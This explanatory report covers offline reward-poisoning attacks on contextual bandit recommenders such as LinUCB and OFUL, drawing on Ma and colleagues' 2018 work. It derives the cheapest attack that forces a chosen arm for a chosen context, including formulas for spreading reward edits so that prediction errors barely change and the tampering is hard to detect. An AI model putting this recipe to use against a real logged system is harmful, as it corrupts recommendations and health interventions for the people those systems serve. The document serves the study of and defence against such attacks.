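# Offline reward poisoning of contextual bandits: forcing a chosen arm for a chosen context

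## How a contextual bandit learns from logged rewards

In offline reward poisoning, an attacker changes some of the rewards in a machine learning system's stored records so that the system, after retraining on them, makes the choice the attacker wants. The target here is a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly picks one option for one person or situation and learns from how well that option did. Websites use contextual bandits to choose articles and advertisements, and health researchers use them to decide when to send a patient a prompt. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) showed that an attacker can choose an option and a kind of person, and force a bandit to pick that option for that kind of person with fairly small changes to the stored rewards. The attack exploits the arithmetic that a bandit uses to turn its records into choices.

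### Contexts, arms and rewards

Suppose a news site has a pool of K articles. When a visitor arrives, the site encodes information about her, such as her age, location and reading history, as a list of d numbers called the context. The articles are called arms. The site picks one to show her and records a reward of 1 if she clicks and 0 if she does not. The reward log stores the context, arm and reward from each visit. The goal is to maximize the total reward over many visits, which in this example is the number of clicks.

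In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) built a bandit of this kind for Yahoo's front page. They reduced more than a thousand facts about each visitor to six numbers. Five measure how strongly the visitor belongs to each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and the sixth is always 1. Many people end up with the same six numbers, so the program treats them identically. Even so, when Li and colleagues replayed recorded traffic through their algorithm, it earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context.

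In medicine, the context describes a patient, the arms are treatments, and the reward is some measure of health. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025) describes contextual bandits as the most common online learning algorithms in trials of digital health tools. It reports on an app that sends notifications about salt intake to people with high blood pressure. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a fuller account of a finished trial in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*. Their system, Oralytics, decided twice a day whether to send each participant a prompt about tooth brushing. The two arms were sending and not sending the prompt, the context included the person's recent brushing and app use, and the reward came mainly from brushing quality, measured by a sensor in the toothbrush. The trial ran from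 September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, who each took part for 70 days.

The site observes only the reward of the article it showed, so it doesn't know whether the visitor would have clicked on a different one. A program that learns to label photographs gets more information, because the correct label shows how good every possible answer would have been. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a site that wants to know whether a group of readers prefers sports to politics. However much data the site collects, it can't find out unless it shows that group both kinds of article at least some of the time.

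So the program has to explore by sometimes picking an arm that looks second best, to learn more about it. The crudest method is to pick at random on a fixed share of visits. Agarwal and colleagues did this on the MSN homepage, with the share set at 33%. The algorithms that Ma and colleagues attack explore more selectively, by giving each arm a bonus that grows with the uncertainty in its estimated reward.

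### Estimating an arm's reward

These algorithms assume that the expected reward is linear in the context. Each arm a has its own unknown vector of d numbers, $\theta_a$, and a visitor with context x who sees article a produces the reward

$$r = x^\top \theta_a + \eta,$$

where $x^\top\theta_a$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up, and $\eta$ is random noise with mean zero. An entry of $\theta_a$ measures how much one feature of the visitor adds to or takes away from the appeal of article a. For clicks the model is only an approximation, since nothing in it keeps the predicted click rate between 0 and 1.

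To estimate $\theta_a$ the program takes the records in which it picked arm a. It stacks their contexts as the rows of a matrix $X_a$ and their rewards as a column $y_a$. Then it applies ridge regression: it looks for the vector that makes the sum of squared prediction errors, plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of the vector, as small as possible. The answer has a closed form,

$$\hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1} X_a^\top y_a, \qquad V_a = X_a^\top X_a + \lambda I,$$

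where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the operator sets (Li and colleagues use 1). The penalty pulls the estimate towards zero, strongly when there are few records and hardly at all when there are many. It also guarantees that the matrix $V_a$ has an inverse, so the formula still works for an article that nobody has seen, whose estimate is simply zero.

Two features of this formula matter for the attack. The rewards enter only through $y_a$, and they enter linearly. For a given visitor x, the estimated reward $x^\top\hat\theta_a$ is a weighted sum of the rewards on record for that arm, with weights that depend on the contexts alone. Anyone who knows the contexts can therefore work out exactly how far a change in any one reward will move the estimate. And because every arm has its own parameter vector, changing the rewards of one article leaves the estimates of all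 the others where they were. (Li and colleagues also give a version in which the articles share some parameters, and there this separation breaks down.)

### The UCB score and its exploration bonus

An estimate from fifteen visits deserves less trust than one from fifteen thousand. Algorithms of the upper confidence bound family, UCB for short, deal with this by computing for each arm the highest expected reward that is still plausible given the data, and picking the arm for which this figure is largest. For the linear model the UCB score of arm a is

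$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha_a \sqrt{x^\top V_a^{-1} x}.$$

The first term is the estimated reward and the second is the exploration bonus. The square root shrinks as the log for arm a gains more contexts similar to x. The program can therefore choose an arm either because the arm has done well with similar visitors or because it has rarely been tried on them.

The form of the bonus comes from a confidence ellipsoid. Suppose that, with high confidence, the true $\theta_a$ lies in the ellipsoid of vectors $\theta$ for which $\sqrt{(\theta-\hat\theta_a)^\top V_a(\theta-\hat\theta_a)}$ is at most $\alpha_a$, which is centred on the estimate $\hat\theta_a$. The UCB score is the largest value of $x^\top\theta$ in this ellipsoid. The ellipsoid is narrow in the directions where the log holds many contexts and wide where it holds few. The two best-known algorithms differ in how they set its size.

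LinUCB, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, uses one constant for every arm:

$$\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(2/\delta)},$$

where δ is the tolerated probability that the bound fails. For δ = 0.05 this gives about 2.36. Li and colleagues warn that the value may be larger than necessary in practice, and that an operator may win more clicks by tuning α directly.

OFUL, whose name stands for "optimism in the face of uncertainty" in linear bandits, comes from Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. Ma and colleagues apply its bound separately to each arm:

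$$\alpha_a = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\det(V_a)^{1/2}\,\det(\lambda I)^{-1/2}}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,S.$$

Here σ measures the size of the noise and S is an upper limit on the length of $\theta_a$. The determinant of $V_a$ grows as records come in, so $\alpha_a$ grows too, but only with the square root of a logarithm. The added complexity corrects a flaw in LinUCB's bound, which treats an arm's rewards as independent of one another once the contexts are known. In a running system, early rewards influence which visitors see the article later. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues list the 2010 paper among several that overlooked this dependence, and prove a bound that allows for it and holds for all rounds simultaneously.

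This dispute hardly matters to an attacker. In both formulas, the exploration bonus depends on the logged contexts and the operator's settings, not on the rewards. An attacker who can alter only rewards can therefore change the first term of the score but not the second.

### A choice between two articles

Suppose a site sorts its visitors into sports readers, with context (1, 0), and politics readers, with context (0, 1), and λ = 1. The site has shown article A to 99 sports readers, of whom 30 clicked, and article B to 15 sports readers, of whom 4 clicked. No politics reader has seen either article. With these contexts, the matrix algebra reduces to counting. An article's estimated reward for a sports reader is its clicks divided by one more than its showings, which gives 30/100 = 0.30 for A and 4/16 = 0.25 for B. The square root in the bonus is one over the square root of the same denominator,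 which gives 0.10 for A and 0.25 for B.

| Size of the bonus | Score of A | Score of B | Article picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 0.320 | 0.300 | A |
| α = 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.375 | B |
| LinUCB formula, δ = 0.05 (α = 2.36) | 0.536 | 0.840 | B |
| OFUL formula, δ = 0.05, σ = 0.5, S = 1 (α = 2.63 for A, 2.48 for B) | 0.563 | 0.870 | B |

A has the better record, and the program picks it under a cautious setting. With α = 0.5 it picks B, because B has been shown only fifteen times and could still be the better article. With the LinUCB formula, the bonus far outweighs the estimates. The program would keep showing B to about fifty more sports readers even if B's estimated reward never rose above 0.25, which illustrates why Li and colleagues thought the formula might make the bonus too large.

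### Retraining in batches

Few deployed systems update their estimates after every visit, as the textbook program does. Ma and colleagues describe sites that update several times an hour, or at night when fewer people visit, and follow a fixed policy between updates. *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025) likewise models a platform that updates its policy only after observing all the rewards in a batch, such as a whole day's interactions.

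Part of the reason is that rewards arrive late. A click may come seconds after the decision and a purchase days after, and the reward is often reported through a different part of the system. Agarwal and colleagues describe a service that records the context and the arm under an identifying key at the moment of choice, waits a set time for a reward with the same key, and joins the two into one record. If no reward arrives, such a system can record a default, such as zero. Retraining also takes money and attention. Yu and Oh (2026), in *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates*, mention expensive data pipelines, privacy checks and human validation. They also prove that a linear bandit can retrain rarely and still perform near-optimally, because the number of retrainings it needs grows only as log log T, where T is the number of rounds.

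Their algorithms still update their uncertainty estimates between retrainings, because contexts and picks are available immediately, but the reward estimates stay fixed. In a UCB learner run this way, the bonus of a frequently shown article would shrink during the day, so the policy would be fixed only in the part of the score that depends on rewards.

Oralytics shows the whole cycle in a medical setting. Each morning, its software fetched the latest sensor data, matched rewards to the decisions that had produced them, and added the completed records to a table. Each Sunday morning, it refitted its reward model to everything in the table and used the result to decide all participants' prompts until the following Sunday. (Oralytics made these decisions from its linear model using Thompson sampling, a randomised method, and had no UCB score.) A reward could therefore sit in the table for up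 to a week before it was first used to fit the model, and it was used again in every later refit.

This interval gives an attacker time to act. On a site that retrains nightly, someone who gets into the database in the evening can study a full day's rewards, work out which ones to change, and change them before the program reads them. The altered policy then serves every visitor until the next retraining. The interval can also be very short. The MSN homepage waited ten minutes for clicks and deployed a new model every five minutes. Its learner learned from each record as it arrived instead of refitting to the whole log, so changing the stored copy an hour later would usually have been too late to affect the model.

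### What the attacker knows and may change

Ma and colleagues study an attacker who wants to make the program pick one target arm for one target context. Their example is an attacker who wants a news service to show a certain article to readers with certain political leanings. They call the attack offline because it alters stored data between updates, whereas an online attack would tamper with feedback while the program is running.

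In Ma and colleagues' model, the attacker fully knows the algorithm, including its settings, and can read the entire log. The attacker can change any reward of any arm by any amount, since the basic version of the model allows a reward to be any real number. The attacker cannot change the contexts or the recorded arm choices, and cannot add or delete records. Ma and colleagues impose this last restriction to simplify the exposition. They note that their approach extends to attackers who also forge or remove records, though the computation could then become a search over combinations. The model assumes that an attacker could obtain the access it describes.

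In the example above, with α = 0.5, the site shows sports readers article B, which has a score of 0.375 against 0.350 for article A. An attacker who prefers A can change three of A's recorded non-clicks to clicks, which raises A's estimated reward to 0.33 and its score to 0.38. Alternatively, the attacker can change just one of B's four clicks to a non-click. This lowers B's score to about 0.31, because B has few recorded showings and each click therefore has a larger effect on its estimated reward. Neither attack changes the bonuses, and after retraining, the next sports reader sees article A.

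## What counts as forcing a choice, and as a small change

Both ways of getting article A shown to sports readers succeed under Ma and colleagues' definition, which requires only that the retrained program pick the target arm, a*, whenever it is given the target context, x*. The attacker also wants the changes to be small, to avoid detection, and researchers measure smallness in several ways that can give conflicting results.

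### Weak and strong attacks

Let $\Delta_a$ be the list of changes the attacker makes to arm a's rewards. After retraining, arm a's UCB score for the target context is

$$s_a = x^{*\top} V_a^{-1} X_a^\top (y_a + \Delta_a) + \alpha_a \sqrt{x^{*\top} V_a^{-1} x^*}.$$

A weak attack makes the target arm's score higher than every other:

$$s_{a^*} > s_a \quad \text{for every } a \neq a^*.$$

A strong attack makes it higher by at least a margin ε, a positive number that the attacker sets:

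$$s_{a^*} \geq s_a + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } a \neq a^*.$$

A weak attack is enough to force the choice. The margin solves a problem that arises when the attacker looks for the smallest change that works.

In the example of the two articles, B leads A by 0.025. B's estimated reward for sports readers is the sum of its rewards divided by 16, so lowering one of those rewards by 0.4 produces a tie. (The basic model lets a reward take any value.) A tie isn't enough, because the program might settle it in favour of B. Any reduction greater than 0.4 works, such as 0.41 or 0.401, so there is no smallest successful change.

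The set of successful changes isn't closed, meaning that it doesn't contain its own boundary. The smallest change would have to lie on that boundary, so no smallest change exists unless the target arm already wins. Replacing > with ≥ and a margin makes the set closed, and the set is convex either way. With a margin of ε = 0.001, the smallest sufficient reduction in the same reward is exactly 0.416.

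The attacker loses almost nothing by using a strong attack instead of a weak one. Every strong attack is also weak, and every weak attack is strong for a small enough ε, because it leaves the target arm ahead of each of finitely many rivals by some positive amount. As ε shrinks towards zero, the minimum cost of a strong attack falls towards the limit that weak attacks can approach but not reach.

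A larger margin also gives the attacker some protection against new data. Suppose the attacker lowers B's reward by 0.416 in the evening, and before the site retrains, one more sports reader sees B and clicks. B's score rises to 0.391, above A's 0.350, and the attack fails. With a margin of 0.05, the attack would have survived that click, but the attacker would have had to lower the reward by 1.2. Ma and colleagues set ε to 0.001 in their experiments, which prevents ties but gives little protection against new data.

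Neither condition suits a program that makes some of its choices at random, since no change of rewards can make it certain to pick a*. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, therefore require only that the program pick a* with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error the attacker tolerates. If the program picks uniformly among K arms on a share q of its visits, the attacker can raise this probability to at most 1 − q(K − 1)/K. For a site with five articles that explored on 33% of visits, as the MSN homepage did, this limit is about 74%.

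Research on learners that resist corrupted rewards uses "strong" and "weak" differently. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) calls an adversary strong if it decides how much to corrupt a reward after seeing which arm the learner picked, and weak if it must decide beforehand. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) uses the terms the same way, but its adversary also sees the uncorrupted reward. Someone who edits a stored log has seen both the arm and the reward, so they are a strong adversary in this sense whatever the margin.

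### Other goals

Forcing a choice is different from making the program perform badly, which is usually measured by regret, the expected reward lost by not always picking the best arm. Forcing one choice may cause very little regret. If sports readers are 1% of visitors, A earns five fewer clicks per hundred showings than B, and nobody else's article changes, the site loses one click in every 2,000 visits. The attack could even help the site, because the two conditions compare estimated scores, not true rewards. A has the better record in the example and may well be the better article. A 2025 taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, summarised by the OECD, sorts attacks on machine learning partly by whether they damage a system's availability, integrity or privacy. In those terms, ruining a recommender's performance is an attack on availability, and forcing one of its choices is an attack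 on integrity.

A seller may want the program to recommend one product to everybody. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) studies this goal for an attacker who interferes with a running system. The attacker succeeds if the program picks an arm from a chosen set on all but a vanishing share of rounds, whoever the user is. The target arm must then win for every context that occurs, a much stronger demand than winning only for x*. In the example, the attacker would also need A to beat B among politics readers, and changing the sports readers' records doesn't affect the politics readers' scores. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker with a short list of target contexts can impose the same condition once for each, but they leave open the case of an infinite or very large set.

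### Rewards, actions and contexts

Attacks also differ in what the attacker alters. *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2021) compares three kinds of attack on a running system. In reward poisoning, the learner sees the true context and picks an arm, and the attacker replaces the resulting reward with any value before the learner receives it. In action poisoning, the attacker swaps the learner's arm for another before the reward is generated, and the learner credits the reward to the arm it originally picked. The attacker can choose which arm produces the reward but can't set its value. In context poisoning, the attacker changes the description of the user before the learner picks an arm, but the reward still depends on the real user.

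Liu and Lai consider context poisoning the hardest to carry out, because the attacker must act before knowing the learner's choice. Telikani and Gandomi (2026) agree in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, and present an attack of this type that doesn't need to see any rewards. Garcelon and colleagues note that an attacker who has infected someone's computer can alter the browsing history that a recommender reads, and they think such changes are subtler and harder to detect than false clicks. If the reward is a purchase, the attacker can't easily fake it from the user's device. This is compatible with Liu and Lai's view, which is about what the attacker knows and controls rather than what the attacker can get access to.

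Altering a context at decision time can make a chosen user receive a chosen article, which resembles the goal of Ma and colleagues. But the program may be working correctly with a wrong description of that user, and other people with the same true context still get the article they would have got anyway. After offline reward poisoning, the program receives correct contexts but has learned something false from its data. It gives the target arm to every person with the target context, and the attacker needs no access to any of them.

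An attacker can edit the rewards, contexts, or arms recorded in a stored log. Editing rewards leaves the exploration bonuses unchanged, but editing a context, or moving a record from one arm to another, changes $V_a$ and therefore the bonuses. The scores then no longer depend linearly on the attacker's changes, and Ma and colleagues warn that finding the best attack could become a non-convex problem.

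### Four measures of a small change

Ma and colleagues measure an attack by its squared Euclidean size, $\sum_a \|\Delta_a\|_2^2$, which is the sum of the squared changes. Garcelon and colleagues add up the absolute changes. Liu and Shroff use Euclidean size for offline attacks and total absolute change for online ones. Liu and Lai count the rounds in which the attacker intervenes, a natural choice for action poisoning because a swapped arm has no size to measure. Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, count the false records that the attacker adds to the starting history of a bandit without contexts.

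The table applies these measures to the same log as before, with 30 clicks in 99 showings for A, 4 in 15 for B, and α = 0.5. Each attack puts A ahead of B by more than 0.001.

| Attack | Squared size | Total absolute change | Records altered | Records added | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower one of B's rewards by 0.45 | 0.2025 | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Lower all 15 of B's rewards by 0.03 | 0.0135 | 0.45 | 15 | 0 | 0.003 |
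| Raise all 99 of A's rewards by 0.03 | 0.0891 | 2.97 | 99 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Add two records of B with reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.010 |
| Add five records of A with reward 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.007 |

The first two attacks leave the program in the same state, because all these readers share one context and only the sum of B's rewards affects its estimate. Both attacks have the same total absolute change, but the first has fifteen times the squared size of the second, and the second alters fifteen times as many records. Total absolute change and squared size can also rank attacks in opposite orders. Raising all of A's rewards has the largest total absolute change in the table, but less than half the squared size of lowering a single reward of B.

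An attacker who minimizes the squared size of the changes spreads them over many records, because squaring makes one large change count more than many small ones with the same total. Small changes may be hard to notice among rewards that vary continuously, such as minutes of reading time, but they would be obvious in a log of clicks, where a reward of 0.97 is impossible. An attacker who has to break into a separate account for each edit would want to alter few records. Ma and colleagues say that the choice of norm depends on the application and that any norm works in their formulation. That doesn't cover the number of altered records, which isn't a norm because it stays the same when every change is doubled.

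Added records need their own measure because the first three measures count them as zero. Unlike edits, they change an arm's bonus as well as its estimate. Two more showings of B without a click lower its estimate from 0.250 to 0.222 and, because B now has more showings, lower its bonus from 0.125 to 0.118. Zeng and colleagues argue that counting added records comes closer to the practical cost of generating fake interactions, such as product reviews. A paid reviewer probably charges about the same for a one-star review as for a five-star one.

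The number of changed rewards is a useful measure of how small a change is only if rewards are bounded. If any value were allowed, the attacker could make A beat every other arm by giving one of A's records an enormous reward, so the count would be 1 no matter how far behind A was. Zeng and colleagues therefore require every false reward to be a value the system could have received.

The choice of measure also affects which attacks a defence's guarantee covers. Designers of robust learning algorithms usually prove a limit on how much performance degrades if the corruption stays within a budget. Liu and colleagues list five ways earlier work measured that corruption, including the sum of the absolute changes, a quantity based on the sum of their squares, and the largest single change multiplied by the number of rounds. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) instead limits the number of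 corrupted rounds and lets the adversary choose the contexts and rewards in those rounds freely. In the table, a budget of 1 for total absolute change covers both attacks that lower B's rewards but not the one that raises A's. A budget of 0.05 for squared size covers only the attack that lowers all of B's rewards slightly.

### The effort ratio

Rewards may be clicks, dollars or minutes, so the size of a change means little until it is compared with the size of the rewards. Ma and colleagues divide one by the other to get the effort ratio,

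$$\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{\|y\|_2} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_a \|\Delta_a\|_2^2}{\sum_a \|y_a\|_2^2}}.$$

In their first simulation, the median ratio over 100 attacks was 0.26. They conclude that the attacker "needs to only manipulate about 26% of the rewards", which misreads their own measure. A ratio of 0.26 means that the vector of changes was 26% as long as the vector of original rewards, so the sum of the squared changes was about 7% of the sum of the squared rewards. The ratio doesn't determine how many rewards the attacker altered, since changing every reward by 26% would also give 0.26.

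The table shows how far apart the effort ratio and the share of records altered can be. The log contains 34 clicks, so the vector of original rewards has length √34, or about 5.83. Lowering one of B's rewards by 0.45 has an effort ratio of 0.077 and alters 0.9% of the records, while raising all of A's rewards by 0.03 has a smaller ratio, 0.051, but alters 87% of them. In the simulation, the share altered was probably well above 26%, because the attack with the smallest squared size generally changes every record of each arm it affects, and there it would have affected at least two of the five arms.

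In Ma and colleagues' results on real clicks, the effort ratio is much larger than the share of rewards changed. When every reward is 0 or 1 and the attacker can only flip them, the effort ratio is the square root of the ratio of flips to original clicks. In a log of 8,000 visits to Yahoo's front page, one attack flipped 82 rewards (1.0%) and had an effort ratio of 0.572, and another flipped nine and had a ratio of 0.189. These figures imply that the log contained only about 250 clicks, and Ma and colleagues attribute the high ratios to the large number of zeros.

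Liu and Shroff use the effort ratio in their experiments and correctly describe it as the attack's cost relative to the norm of the original rewards. But it is a poor basis for comparing attacks on different logs, because the denominator includes the rewards of arms that the attack never touches. If the site in the example had other articles with 306 clicks between them, and none of them scored high enough to beat A, the same attacks would work and every effort ratio would fall by more than two thirds.

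## The attack as a quadratic programme

With a goal and a measure of size settled, the attacker has an optimization problem to solve. Ma and colleagues use the squared Euclidean size and look for the cheapest strong attack:

$$\min_{\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_K}\ \sum_{a}\|\Delta_a\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{a^*} \ge s_a + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } a \ne a^*.$$

The unknowns are the reward changes, one for each record, so a log of 1,000 records gives 1,000 unknowns. With five arms there are four conditions, one for each arm other than the target. Minimizing a sum of squares under conditions that are linear in the unknowns is an optimization problem called a quadratic programme. Liu and Shroff arrive at the same kind of problem for bandits that ignore the context and compare average rewards.

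### The premise that makes the problem convex

A quadratic programme that minimizes a sum of squares is convex. The sum is a bowl-shaped function, and any weighted average of two successful attacks is also a successful attack. A solver that keeps reducing the sum therefore can't get stuck at an attack that is better than similar attacks but not the best overall. If any strong attack exists, exactly one has the smallest sum of squares, and standard software finds it quickly.

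The conditions are linear only because the exploration bonus doesn't depend on the rewards. Each score is therefore a fixed number plus a weighted sum of the attacker's changes.

Ma and colleagues don't state this premise in full. They allow the multiplier $\alpha_a$ in the bonus to depend on "observed data", which would include rewards, and they say their attack works against any algorithm with a score of this form. But the premise holds for LinUCB and OFUL, the two algorithms they name.

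It can fail for newer algorithms that estimate how noisy the rewards are. OFUL's operator has to supply a noise level in advance, and a cautious operator will set it too high, which makes every bonus too large. *Noise-Adaptive Confidence Sets for Linear Bandits and Application to Bayesian Optimization* (Jun and Kim, 2024) constructs bonuses that adapt to the actual noise. Because an algorithm can estimate the noise level only from the rewards, an attacker who alters the rewards can also alter these bonuses.

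A small example shows how this breaks convexity. Suppose the target arm has two records with the same context and the same reward, and its bonus grows with the scatter of its rewards. Raising the first reward and lowering the second by the same amount leaves the estimate unchanged but increases the bonus, which may be enough for the target arm to win. Lowering the first and raising the second works equally well. The midpoint of these two attacks leaves the rewards unchanged, so it fails. Without convexity, a solver may settle on an attack that changes the rewards more than necessary. This is inconvenient for the attacker but gives the learner little protection, because such an attack can still succeed.

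### The influence of a record

The cheapest attack has a simple form, which Ma and colleagues leave to the solver. Let $u_a$ be arm a's score for the target context before the attack, and define

$$p_a = X_a V_a^{-1} x^*.$$

This vector has one entry for each of the arm's records. The entry is the record's influence: the amount by which the arm's estimated reward for the target context changes when that record's reward rises by one. After the attack, the arm's score is

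$$s_a = u_a + p_a^\top \Delta_a.$$

A record whose context resembles the target context has a large positive influence. If its context has nothing in common with the target, its influence is zero. If its context points the opposite way, its influence is negative, so raising its reward lowers the estimate for $x^*$.

Suppose the attacker wants to move one arm's estimate by an amount c. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $p_a^\top\Delta_a$ is at most the length of $p_a$ times the length of $\Delta_a$. The squared size of the changes is therefore at least

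$$\frac{c^2}{\|p_a\|_2^2},$$

and the attacker achieves this minimum only with

$$\Delta_a = \frac{c}{\|p_a\|_2^2}\, p_a.$$

The attack changes each reward in proportion to its influence, so rewards with more influence change more, but every reward with any influence changes.

The quantity $1/\|p_a\|_2^2$ is the squared size of the reward change needed to move the arm's estimate by one. For the sports readers in the earlier example, each of article B's 15 records has an influence of 1/16, so the quantity is 256/15, or about 17. Each of article A's 99 records has an influence of 1/100, so the quantity is about 101. For the same shift in the estimate, the squared size of the change is therefore nearly six times as large for A as for B. If an arm has no relevant records, no change to its rewards can move its estimate, which can make an attack impossible.

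The attacker spreads the changes evenly because the objective is the sum of their squares. An attacker who minimized the total absolute change would do best to put an arm's whole shift on its most influential record.

The changes are also hard to see because they are linear in the context. A record with context $x_i$ has influence $x_i^\top V_a^{-1}x^*$, so the change to its reward is linear in $x_i$. The altered rewards are exactly what the log would contain if the arm's parameter vector $\theta_a$ had been different and the noise the same. Anyone who fits a linear model by ordinary least squares therefore gets the same prediction errors before and after the attack, and with ridge regression and a long log the errors are nearly the same. If the program used a noise-adaptive bonus, estimating the noise from these errors, the attack would hardly change the bonus, and the same attack with a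 slightly larger margin would usually still succeed.

Ordinary reward noise enters the estimate through the same influences. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) splits the error of a ridge estimate into a pull towards zero from the penalty and a sum, over records, of each record's noise times what this report calls its influence. If the noise is independent across records with standard deviation σ, the sum has standard deviation $\sigma\|p_a\|_2$, which is the estimate's standard error. Moving the estimate by k standard errors therefore takes a vector of changes of length at least kσ, however many records the arm has. When the target arm trails only one rival, by two or three standard errors, the attacker needs a vector of changes over the whole log no longer than two or three times the standard deviation of the noise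 in a single reward.

### One common level

It remains to decide how far to move each arm. Suppose the rivals may keep scores up to some level ℓ, and the target arm must therefore reach ℓ + ε. Rivals already at or below ℓ need no changes. Rivals above ℓ come down exactly to ℓ, since pushing them further costs more and achieves nothing. Once the attacker has chosen ℓ, the rest of the attack follows, and a problem with 1,000 unknowns has become a problem with one. For a target arm that has to rise, the cost is

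$$C(\ell) = \frac{(\ell + \varepsilon - u_{a^*})^2}{\|p_{a^*}\|_2^2} + \sum_{a:\,u_a > \ell} \frac{(u_a - \ell)^2}{\|p_a\|_2^2}.$$

Raising ℓ makes the first term larger and the others smaller. At the best level the two effects cancel:

$$\frac{\ell + \varepsilon - u_{a^*}}{\|p_{a^*}\|_2^2} = \sum_{a:\,u_a > \ell} \frac{u_a - \ell}{\|p_a\|_2^2}.$$

Apart from the tiny margin, ℓ is therefore a weighted average of the original scores of the target arm and the rivals whose scores the attack lowers, with the prices as weights. Arms with higher prices stay closer to their original scores.

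To find which rivals' scores to lower, the attacker can start by averaging the strongest rival's score with the target's. If the next strongest rival scores above this average, the attacker includes its score and recomputes the average. The process stops when the next rival scores below the average.

In the example with sports readers and α = 0.5, A is the target with a score of 0.350 and B leads with 0.375. For a margin of 0.001, the best attack lowers B by 0.022 and raises A by only 0.004, because shifting A's score by the same amount takes a much larger attack. Its squared size is 0.0099, against 0.0115 for the best attack on B's rewards alone. This 14% reduction requires altering all 99 of A's records, each by about 0.004, as well as all 15 of B's.

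Few real attackers would make that trade. In *Adversarial Attacks in Sequential Decision Making and Control*, a doctoral thesis that includes the attack, Ma (2021) explains that an attacker can attract attention either by changing individual data points too much or by interfering too often. The quadratic programme guards only against large individual changes.

Adding more strong rivals increases the attack's minimum objective value only a little, because raising the target arm helps against all rivals at once, while lowering a rival helps only against that one. If all arms have the same weight in the objective and R rivals lead the target by the same gap, the best attack raises the target by R/(R + 1) of the gap and lowers each rival by the remaining 1/(R + 1). Its objective value is R/(R + 1) times that of raising the target arm alone, so going from one such rival to a hundred less than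 doubles it.

### Two arms with four records each

In a small example, arms A and B each have three logged records with context (1, 0) and one with context (0, 1), and the ridge parameter λ is 1. A's three rewards at (1, 0) are each 1, and all other rewards are 0. The attacker wants the program to pick B for the context (1, 0).

For each arm, $V_a$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 2. The estimated reward at (1, 0) is the sum of the three rewards logged there, divided by 4, which gives 0.75 for A and 0 for B. Both arms have the same logged contexts and therefore the same bonus, so the bonus cancels when we compare them, for any α.

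Each record at (1, 0) has influence 1/4, and the record at (0, 1) has influence 0. The squared length of $p_a$ is therefore 3/16 for both arms. With equal prices, and ignoring the margin, the common level lies halfway between the two estimates, at 0.375. Each arm has to move by 0.375, and each of its three relevant rewards changes by

$$\frac{0.375}{3/16}\times\frac14 = 0.5.$$

| Records | Influence of each | Reward before | Reward after |
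|---|---|---|---|
| A, three at (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, one at (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, three at (1, 0) | 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, one at (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six relevant rewards end up at about 0.5. With a margin of 0.001, A's are 0.4993 and B's are 0.5007, so the learner picks B. The sum of squared changes is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. If the attacker changed only A's rewards, all three would have to fall from 1 to 0, and the sum would be 3. Changing only B's rewards would also give 3. Changing both arms' rewards halves the sum because twice as many rewards move, but each moves half as far, which quarters its squared change.

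Even the smallest attack on this tiny log is large. Its effort ratio is √(1.5/3), or about 0.71, and it alters three quarters of the records. Before the attack, A had a perfect record for this context and B had never earned anything. Afterwards, the log contains no evidence that A is better. If the rewards were clicks, recorded as 0 or 1, a value of 0.5 would be impossible and the attacker would have to solve a different problem.

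### The synthetic experiment

Ma and colleagues tested the attack on artificial data with five arms and ten-dimensional contexts. They drew each arm's parameter vector and 1,000 logged contexts at random from the vectors of length 1. For each context, they generated a reward for every arm, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and then picked one arm to log at random, somewhat favouring arms with higher rewards. The learner was OFUL with λ = 1 and δ = 0.05.

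They drew the target context at random as well, and chose as the target arm the one with the lowest score for that context. With a margin of 0.001, they ran 100 trials, each with new arms, a new log and a new target context. All 100 attacks succeeded, with the median effort ratio of 0.26 mentioned earlier. (Ma's thesis repeats both the experiment and the misreading of this ratio as a share of rewards.)

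The experiment's setup guaranteed the perfect success rate. The attacker knew the algorithm and the whole log, could set rewards to any value, and faced a learner that makes no random choices. With about 200 records per arm in random directions, every arm also had records with some influence on the target context, so an attack had to exist and a solver would find it. The more informative result is the size of the reward changes needed, which Ma and colleagues measured for the hardest choice of arm by always targeting the one with the lowest score.

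They describe one trial in detail, in which arm 2 was the target:

| Arm | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0 |
| 2 (target) | 0.097 | 0.605 | +0.508 |
| 3 | 0.959 | 0.604 | −0.355 |
| 4 | 0.507 | 0.507 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.818 | 0.604 | −0.214 |

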